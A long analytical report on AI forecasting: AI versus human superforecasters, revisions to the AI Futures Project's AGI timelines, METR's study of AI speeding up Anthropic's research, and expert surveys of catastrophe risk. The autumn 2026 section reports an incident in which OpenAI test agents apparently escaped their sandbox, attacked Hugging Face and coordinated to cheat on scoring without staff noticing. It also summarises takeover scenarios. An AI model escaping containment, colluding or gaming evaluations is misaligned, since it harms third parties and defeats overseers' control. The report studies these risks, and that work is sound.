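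- The human score is a snapshot from 2024, and the superforecasters mostly worked alone and hardly updated their forecasts. In earlier research, teams were consistently more accurate than individuals.
- Many questions, such as whether a month will be the warmest on record, reward access to data more than judgement.
- AI systems may copy the prices on prediction markets. One earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

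The last objection is true of most systems but less convincing for the best one. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of 527 entrants on ForecastBench did worse on market questions than they would have done by repeating the price they were given. Cassi scored 5.67 points above that level on the benchmark's 100-point scale, and the superforecasters, who had also seen the market prices, scored 4.67 points above it. Neither result was strong enough to rule out luck after Dominus allowed for the number of entrants. On this evidence, Cassi added about as much to the market's information as the superforecasters did, although it may have seen more recent prices.

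In other comparisons, people stayed ahead of AI for longer. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Metaculus's professional forecasters beat its AI entrants in each of four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, three times by a statistically significant margin. It also questions the reliability of studies that test AI on questions whose answers are already known, because the AI may have access to those answers. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* still ranked the best professionals ahead of AI, but predicted that AI would catch up in about six months.

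On 5 September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. According to the Hindustan Times, Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The contest rewards forecasters for staying close to the truth for as long as possible, which probably helps software that can check the news constantly, and the entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, calls such wins "exhibition results" but accepts that AI is now close to human performance.

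Success on these questions does not show that AI can forecast its own progress. AI systems were among the forecasters who gave a 5% chance of a Millennium problem being solved in 2026. About a year before Alexander's November 2026 article, the Forecasting Research Institute also found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand what a condition meant. Experts told Alexander that AI was probably still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and the institute is preparing a new test.

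Forecasting what an event would cause is even harder than forecasting what would accompany it. Researchers cannot rerun an election with a different winner, so the institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which they can return to a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

AI forecasters remain almost untested on long-range questions. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the ForecastBench questions with known answers are mostly those with the shortest horizons. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, thinks people still have an advantage on questions that span years, but competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check.

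## Why expected dates moved later, then earlier, in 2025 and 2026

Since April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has explained each change to its forecast dates, which few forecasters do. By January 2026, its members expected human-level AI to arrive two to four years later than they had predicted in spring 2025. By November 2026, they expected it earlier than they had in spring 2025.

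The group forecasts several milestones that are easy to confuse:

- A **superhuman coder** does the work of a leading AI company's programmers as if each were as good as the best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies.
- An **automated coder** is good enough that the company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.
- With a **superhuman AI researcher**, the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.
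- **Top-expert-dominating AI** is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all mental work. The group means this when it gives a date for AGI.

These are the median forecasts of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| Around January 2026 | AGI | About 2030 | 2035 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
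| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

### How *AI 2027* got its date

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Alexander and others, describes a scenario in which, by the end of 2027, AI agents develop into a superintelligence with goals its makers did not intend. In one of its endings, AI wipes out humanity around 2030. The details were not meant to be likely. In a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular kind of goal the AI develops.

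One of the forecasting models in the appendices extended the trend in METR's time horizon to a length that seemed to correspond to a superhuman coder, allowing for AI speeding up research along the way. With Lifland's central estimates, the model predicted that such a coder would arrive in September 2028 if the horizon kept doubling at a steady rate, and in January 2027 if each doubling took less time than the one before.

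The argument for the faster curve is that AI able to beat people at tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, which doubling at a constant rate never reaches. If each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. The writer titotal found flaws in the model. A common complaint was that it gave people who doubted an early intelligence explosion no new reason to expect one.

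The year in the title was roughly the authors' most likely year, not their median. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030 and 47% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total chance first passes 50%. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than the December 2028 median from the model's full range of simulations, because he allowed for mistakes in the model.

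Forecasts written as stories also tend to give dates that are too early. A writer who always picks the most likely next step gives each step about its usual length. But a step that usually takes four months can easily finish eight months late and can't finish more than four months early, so a long chain of steps will probably take longer than it does in the story.

### The move to later dates

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many people found it a smaller advance than they had expected, and some took it as a sign that progress was slowing. But *Checking in on AI-2027*, written that autumn, found that nearly everything the AI 2027 scenario had predicted for August had happened by the end of September.

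Lifland seems to have changed his forecast for reasons other than GPT-5. His median for AGI had already moved from 2031 to 2033 in July, after corrections to the forecasting model and METR's finding that AI had slowed experienced developers down. It moved to 2035 in November because of early results from a new forecasting model, which the group published at the end of December.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) compares the old and new models using Lifland's central estimates. The date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031, for these reasons:

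| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI gives less help with research before it reaches the milestone | 2 years |
| New estimates for other inputs, mostly about the time horizon | 1 year |
| Slower expected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as researchers | 1 year |

The two-year delay came mostly from correcting mistakes. The old model assumed that if AI permanently doubled research output, software would permanently improve twice as fast. This ignored that improvements tend to become harder to find, an effect included in the growth equation for AI research. The old model also overestimated the contribution of AI at intermediate levels of ability, and a bug caused about half of that error.

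Only about 0.6 years of the five-year shift came directly from measurements of new AI systems, whose 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than Lifland expected. Some of the change in expected computing power may also reflect new information. But most of the shift came from the group reinterpreting evidence it already had, as it acknowledged.

The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported in January 2026 that the group had delayed its "doom timeline", and quoted Kokotajlo's remark that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. Progress was indeed slower, but that explained only a small part of the new date, so readers could easily have misunderstood why the date changed.

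Lifland moved the model's date for an automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors and possible data shortages. Kokotajlo kept the model's median, although he felt intuitively that the milestone could not be more than five years away. He thought the growth of time horizons would more likely than not slow within a year or two, because companies could not keep increasing one kind of training so quickly. He also had private information that pointed to earlier dates, and he expected his next revision to move the date earlier.

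### Earlier dates in April, little change in August

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published on 2 April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their dates for an automated coder about a year and a half earlier. METR had revised its time-horizon measurements, and newly tested models were still on the faster trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo therefore cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

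Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. That removes about 1.6 doublings, which at four months each brings the date forward by about six months. The change came from his judgement about what a model with a given horizon can do, rather than from a measurement of how fast horizons were growing.

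They gave some weight to three other signs. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Researchers they respected at AI companies still expected automated research sooner than the group did. And events had moved about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a pace that would put an automated coder in 2028. But that percentage depended heavily on what the group counted. The group estimated that AI's boost to research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point.

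By summer the group wanted a better starting point than the time horizon, since nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published on 16 August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They extrapolated the uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means no speedup.

Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Growth in that amount from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date around May 2028. Anthropic's staff had put their uplift at about 4 in an internal survey in April. That starting point, combined with the 3.5-month doubling time that the group calculated from staff surveys, would shorten the wait to about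 nine months.

Kokotajlo had reason to discount what the staff said. METR (2026) notes that surveys have generally found larger productivity gains than experiments, though it still considers surveys useful. His estimates based on uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave about the same date, and the forecasts moved only slightly.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Four METR researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from 12 August to 29 October. They reported on 5 November that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true rate was 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

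Most of the measurable evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data included three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October. Anthropic's published estimate without them had been 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

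METR was confident that the company had not achieved this by increasing its training computing power faster than before. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, mainly by assisting human researchers rather than working alone. In informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because staff gave them with little thought and they described individual productivity, not the speed of the whole company.

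A company's researchers can become much more productive while its progress speeds up only slightly, because progress also depends on computing power. If doubling research labour made progress 30% faster, for example, making it 1.7 times as fast would take four times the labour (1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 1.7). Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, had calculated in July that Anthropic's researchers were more than twice as productive, based on their approving eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Others at METR disagreed, and the calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

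METR gave reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. The index concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check, and Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. But some growth rates had risen again very recently. In its summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, METR adds that causes other than AI probably mattered a great deal when the acceleration began in late 2025.

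### The new dates

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They took METR's findings to mean that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. (If the total speed-up is 1.9 times and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the speed-up from AI alone is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7.) That was five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

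They then estimated the date of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's "research taste" (its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in productivity that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research benefit of each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
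| Keep only the simulations from their main model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The final forecasts combined these results with judgement. The medians fell between May and November 2027, and the forecasters gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028.

All of these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The group had left this unclear until August, when it decided to forecast what would happen if work went as fast as technically feasible. The assumption matters more than it used to, since Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in September and the forecasters also want a pause. If companies or governments slow down, the milestone could arrive years later without proving the forecast wrong.

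### Missing data, one company and recent points

Outsiders cannot check much of METR's evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that publishing the details could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was helping.

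METR's researchers saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but they weren't confident, because their view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the project. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that they also disagreed among themselves. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, but it depends on them for access. Mother Jones notes that one of the report's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it.

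About two weeks after METR's report, however, OpenAI published richer data on its own research. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI found only a small increase in the pace of progress on a similar measure. Anthropic may be ahead in using AI for research, but if the acceleration were a general result of better models, OpenAI should probably have seen more of it.

A third problem is that the new forecasts rely heavily on one uncertain number, the total speed-up. If it were 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, and AI still accounted for 80% of the gain, AI's contribution would be a speed-up of about 1.24. That would not have surprised the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

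The February 2027 date is especially fragile. It comes from the small fraction of simulations that matched METR's figure, and a model that assigned the actual result such a low probability may be wrong in a way that selecting simulations can't fix. The date moved later when the group also required the simulations to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. The group looked for the reason its model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

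The simpler extrapolations also have weaknesses. The one based on automation levels probably relies on an index, described in Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The share of Anthropic's AI R&D work at the second-highest level had risen to 26% by August, but Anthropic had not recorded full autonomy in any area. Six months of growth at one level is weak evidence about when AI will reach the next, and the last tasks to be automated could be the hardest.

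Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters were right to move but that some went too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised if none existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. He also asks why people needed METR to persuade them when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x about six weeks before the report. Kokotajlo similarly expected in December that his next revision would move his dates earlier, and such an expectation is usually a reason to revise at once.

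The group's record is one reason to take its dates seriously. In the AI Digest survey for 2025, AI Futures Project staff Jonas Vollmer and Thomas Larsen finished 10th and 16th out of 413, and Kokotajlo finished 41st. But among their worst errors, they expected too much progress on tests of programming and AI research, the abilities that matter most for these dates.

### 2027 and 2050

LEAP's experts gave a median of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from different definitions. A superhuman AI researcher needs to master only one kind of work, and it counts even if the company that has it never sells it. LEAP's definition of AGI requires a product that does nearly all non-physical work at an acceptable price, and a majority of the panel has to agree that it exists.

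This explains less than it seems to, because top-expert-dominating AI is in one way a higher standard than LEAP's. It has to match the best experts rather than a professional at the 90th percentile, yet the AI Futures Project's members still thought it could well arrive before 2028.

Some of the remaining difference comes from when the forecasters were asked. LEAP's panel answered in April and May 2026, before METR's report and before AI solved its first Millennium problem. At about that time, Lifland's median for top-expert-dominating AI was probably around mid-2033, about a year and a half earlier than his January median. His median was therefore already roughly 17 years earlier than LEAP's, and later events cannot have caused that gap.

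Most of the difference therefore seems to come from who answered. The November update's six authors work together and study this question full time, a job people are more likely to choose if they expect AI to transform the world soon. LEAP's panel is much larger and broader, and many of its members have probably never modelled how AI might speed up its own development. The specialists know the evidence better, but a small group is more likely to share mistakes. LEAP's experts also weren't told to assume that nobody would slow AI down, which could explain a few more years of the difference. If the institute repeats its AGI question, the answers will show how much the events of autumn 2026 changed a broader group's forecasts.

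### Reasons for moving a date

New data are the best reason to change a forecast, and they clearly mattered in April and November 2026. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from Greenblatt's organisation, Redwood Research, describes another case. A forecaster had expected time horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. They turned out to be about 20 times as long, and he now expects faster progress. The AI Impacts date for HLMI moved 13 years between 2022 and 2023, probably also in response to events.

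A change to a forecasting model can move an expected date as far as real events can, as it did in December 2025. Such a revision can improve the forecast, but it isn't evidence that AI has slowed down, because it corrects an earlier mistake.

Changes in definition are harder to notice because the headlines look alike. The AI Futures Project changed its main milestone from a superhuman coder to an automated coder, which is somewhat easier to achieve, and then to a superhuman AI researcher, which is harder. Someone who compared only the headline dates would misjudge how far opinion had moved. The AI Impacts dates for every task and for every job are decades apart, which shows how much the definition can affect a forecast.

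The respondents can also change, as they did between the 2006 Dartmouth poll and the 2009 poll of AGI researchers. The AI Futures Project's respondents changed in August 2026, when Brendan Halstead gave his own forecasts for the first time. Tracking Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts separately avoids this problem.

Forecasters also influence one another. Kokotajlo used a five-month doubling time for uplift, longer than the surveys implied, partly out of respect for Lifland's and Greenblatt's opinions. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, gives a 50% chance in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. He says he mostly defers to the group's forecasts, and prefers Lifland's later dates partly because he tends to agree with Lifland in conversation.

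Deferring to people who know more is often sensible, but it makes agreement less informative. The six forecasters in the November update all settled on 2027, but they had read the same report, used the same models and discussed the results with each other, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than six independent forecasts would have been.

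## Expected benefits and harms, and why the balance shifts

In the AI Impacts surveys, the expected date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and its expected outcomes have moved separately. Between 2016 and 2022, the date hardly changed, but Grace and colleagues report that the median chance of an "extremely good" outcome fell from 20% to 10%. Between 2022 and 2023, the date moved 13 years earlier, and the mean chance of an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%, though the median was 5% in all three surveys.

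Respondents answer the outcome question on the assumption that HLMI will exist at some point, so expecting it sooner should change their answers only if they think an earlier arrival makes the outcome better or worse.

### Dividing 100% among five outcomes

As in Müller and Bostrom's survey, respondents divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", such as human extinction. In 2023, 68% of the 2,704 people who answered thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. Almost two-thirds of all respondents gave some probability to both extremes.

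For example, a researcher might give the five outcomes 30%, 35%, 20%, 10% and 5%. This researcher thinks good outcomes are more than four times as likely as bad ones, but still sees a 5% chance of something like extinction. A newspaper could accurately describe the researcher as optimistic or as worried about human extinction.

A reader of Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, argued that AI able to cure all diseases would also be much more capable of killing everyone, and that many of the safe futures are ones in which AI never becomes that powerful. On this view, more powerful AI makes both very good and very bad outcomes more likely, and moderate ones less likely.

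Researchers also disagree about whether faster progress is desirable. AI Impacts asked them which speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In December 2024, 34% chose faster, 34% chose slower and 29% chose the current speed, according to Portfolio. The share who wanted "much slower" progress had risen from 5% to 9% in a year. They agreed more about safety research, which 72% wanted society to prioritise more, up from 49% in 2016.

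### From 5% to 10%

AI Impacts also asks for the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% in 2023 and 10% in December 2024. These figures cover more than extinction, because disempowerment could mean that people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% exaggerates the change in opinion, since the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People usually answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump that far once just over half of respondents say 10% or more. Across the three versions of the question, about 47% did so in 2023 and 51% in 2024.

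The mean is much higher than the median because the answers are lopsided. In 2023 the middle 90% of them ran from 0% to 70%, as Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible can be only a few points below a median of 5%, while someone who thinks disaster likely can be 65 points above it. Ten answers chosen to resemble the 2024 results show the effect:

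0%, 1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 15%, 25%, 45%, 70%

The median is 10% and the mean is 18.2%. The estimates of the three most worried people make up more than three-quarters of the total. In the real survey, a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more, so neither the median nor the mean describes a view that most of them share.

### What forecasters expect to gain

In its survey of April and May 2026, LEAP asked about AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years, and about four human abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these results:

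| Share of each group expecting that | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect will be somewhat or very positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| People will become better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| People will become worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

Experts were also more hopeful than the public about people's ability to make difficult decisions. About 58% of experts expected people to get better at this, compared with 37% of the public, while 39% of the public expected people to get worse. Relationships are the exception, because most experts expect AI to harm them and the public agrees. Some experts evidently expect AI to weaken friendships but still judge its overall effect to be positive.

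The gap between experts and the public was wider in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey. Portfolio reports that 56% of Pew's AI experts and 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years. The expert figures from LEAP and Pew are almost identical, but LEAP's public is far more hopeful than Pew's, perhaps because LEAP's public participants have more experience of forecasting. The two surveys may also have offered different answer options.

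In an earlier poll, which the firm Generation Lab ran in 2023, 72% of 216 American computer science professors were also at least somewhat optimistic about where AI would end up, and 17% were pessimistic.

These questions cover whether the effect will be good or bad, but not how large it will be. Forecasts of particular gains come from other sources, such as Karger and colleagues' survey of economists. LEAP's ninth survey, in May and June 2026, was about harm, and the institute chose benefits for the next one as a counterpoint.

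### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

For the ninth survey, the Forecasting Research Institute used essentially the same definition of a catastrophe as in its 2022 tournament, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities that AI would directly cause one:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
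| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The long-run risk is five times higher under rapid progress. Forecasters on both sides attributed this to governments and society having less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a tenth of humanity would die, because some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

Experts attributed about two-thirds of this century's catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Those who gave AI a large share thought it was becoming so involved in everything that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others thought the other dangers were serious and largely separate from AI.

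The panel thought smaller disasters were likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Superforecasters were the most likely to expect a positive overall effect and also gave disaster the highest probability, while the public was lowest on both, so the groups do not fit the usual division into optimists and pessimists.

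Some harms on the panel's list involve no deaths. The median expert gave about a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Experts who forecast more such changes expected AI to strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

### The MIT Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), an MIT study, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds in late 2025. The experts judged 24 kinds of risk, including discrimination, cyberattacks and the concentration of power. The Australian trade publication IDM reports that they judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030.

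That seems to contradict LEAP's experts, who put the risk by 2030 at 1% or less. But the two studies use "catastrophe" for very different events:

| | MIT Delphi catastrophe | LEAP catastrophe | LEAP's smaller harm event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | More than 1 million | More than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million | At least 50 |
| Other ways to qualify | More than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy | None | $100 billion in damage |
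| Experts' forecast | Above 10% by 2030 for 18 of 24 risks | 0.08% (slow) or 1% (rapid) by 2030 | 62% by 2050 |

A single severe hurricane can cause $100 billion in losses, so the Delphi definition is much closer to LEAP's smaller harm event than to its catastrophe. LEAP's experts also gave a 25% chance that the smaller event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031. Multiplying this by the 62% chance that it happens at all gives roughly 16% by 2031, which is of the same order of magnitude as the Delphi results.

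The Delphi forecasts are still high when taken together. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Many of the risks overlap, which lowers the total. For example, a cyberattack could also count as "dangerous capabilities". But experts who rate one category at a time may never consider the combined probability their answers imply.

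The panel also estimated that cost-effective precautions would lower every risk, but that five would stay above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. Experts disagreed about which risks mattered most. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, although only 27% of experts put them among their top three.

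News reports have compared the study with forecasts of extinction. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* quotes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, adds that not all estimates are so alarming, and then gives the Delphi study's 10%, which is the probability of a less alarming event.

### The alarm of autumn 2026

For most of the two years before July 2026, people who predicted disaster from AI had seemed to be losing the argument. That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolated environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored and cheat on it, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí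 bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The staff running the test had not known this was happening, and other companies soon disclosed similar incidents, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*.

Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in early September and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI act as people intend), publicly agreed and gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the chance of this happening within the next decade. According to Financial Express' *AI could kill all humans*, Hubinger's reasons were that researchers did not yet have a plan for aligning AI far more capable than people and were not clearly on track to find one. Hubinger thought the risk from current models was low.

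Other researchers then gave estimates of their own. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Hinton mentions AI that designs viruses or carries out devastating cyberattacks. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that everyone dies at about half. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that such figures rest on different assumptions:

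| Researcher | Chance of extinction | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Ten years | None stated |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | Ten years | None stated |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | None stated | None stated |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | None stated | None stated |
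| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |

If the risk is spread evenly over the period, 10% in ten years is about 1% a year, and 70% in three years is about 33% a year. But Williams described a world in which nobody intervenes, and could consistently give a much lower figure for the world as it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky prefers not to give a percentage. He claims that everyone will die if companies build superhuman AI with present methods.

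The warnings became more urgent in November, after METR reported that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, had already warned in September of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). He now saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Ajeya Cotra of METR expected that AI emerging from a cycle of self-improvement could quickly develop new weapons and easily defeat humanity. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports Cotra's view and Christiano's six-month warning, which it calls an outlier even among people who fear such outcomes. Most of them think the extreme risks are a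 few years away.

These are the views of individuals, many of whom know each other well. Christiano and Cotra are married. Nanda spoke in a series of interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research. Palisade found participants through its own contacts and says members of safety teams are over-represented. People with something alarming to say were also more willing to take part. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her salary.

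Hubinger's 10% is a much more pessimistic forecast than the AI Impacts median of 10%, because it covers only extinction within ten years, while the median researcher was also counting disempowerment and had no deadline. We can learn from the statements that some well-informed people are very worried, and why, but not how common the worry is.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

After giving his 10% estimate, Hinton said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to using such numbers in policy for the same reason. They say a sound probability can come either from past records, as when an insurer counts car accidents, or from a precise model, as when a poker player calculates the odds from the rules of the game. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither, so they rely on personal judgement, and their estimates differ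 by factors of ten or a hundred.

The effects of policies are just as uncertain. A government that restricts AI gives up benefits that nobody can measure, and the restriction might increase the danger, for example by concentrating powerful systems in a few hands. Multiplying a guessed probability by a guessed loss looks like cost–benefit analysis, but the result is no more reliable than the guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make society more resilient whichever forecast is right.

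The survey results support the first part of this argument. Answers range up to 100%, and Hanania concludes from this spread that the field "can't agree on anything". Scoring the forecasts will not resolve the disagreement either, because Brier scores barely distinguish between very small probabilities.

One reply is that policy may not need a precise number. Another of Hanania's readers argued that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for much the same response, since both are far too high. This is convincing for measures with small drawbacks, such as safety testing, which would be worthwhile at either figure, but weaker for measures with large ones. A measure that removed a tenth of the risk would lower a 17% chance by 1.7 percentage points and a 2% chance by 0.2. A government considering a long halt to AI development, which might delay medical research, could reasonably decide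 differently in the two cases.

Grace's reply that governments have to act on somebody's guesses anyway is harder to dismiss. A government that does nothing because the estimates are unreliable acts as if the risk were small. Choosing resilience avoids part of this problem, but officials still need some idea of which disasters to prepare for and how much to spend.

Low estimates of harm can also be misused to argue against regulation. Some forecasters may expect little harm because they expect governments to step in. LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count as restricting a first release because Anthropic had already released the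 models.

### What moves the balance

An expected speed-up can raise a forecast of harm even if the forecaster's opinion of AI stays the same. Suppose someone accepts LEAP's figures, a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 under rapid progress and 2% under slow progress, and for simplicity ignores the moderate scenario. If they think rapid progress has a 20% chance, their overall risk is

(0.20 × 10%) + (0.80 × 2%) = 3.6%

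If new evidence raises that figure from 20% to 50%, the overall risk becomes 6%. This probably explains some of the autumn alarm, since the METR report was about the pace of research and contained no new evidence that AI would turn on people. The July attack did provide such evidence.

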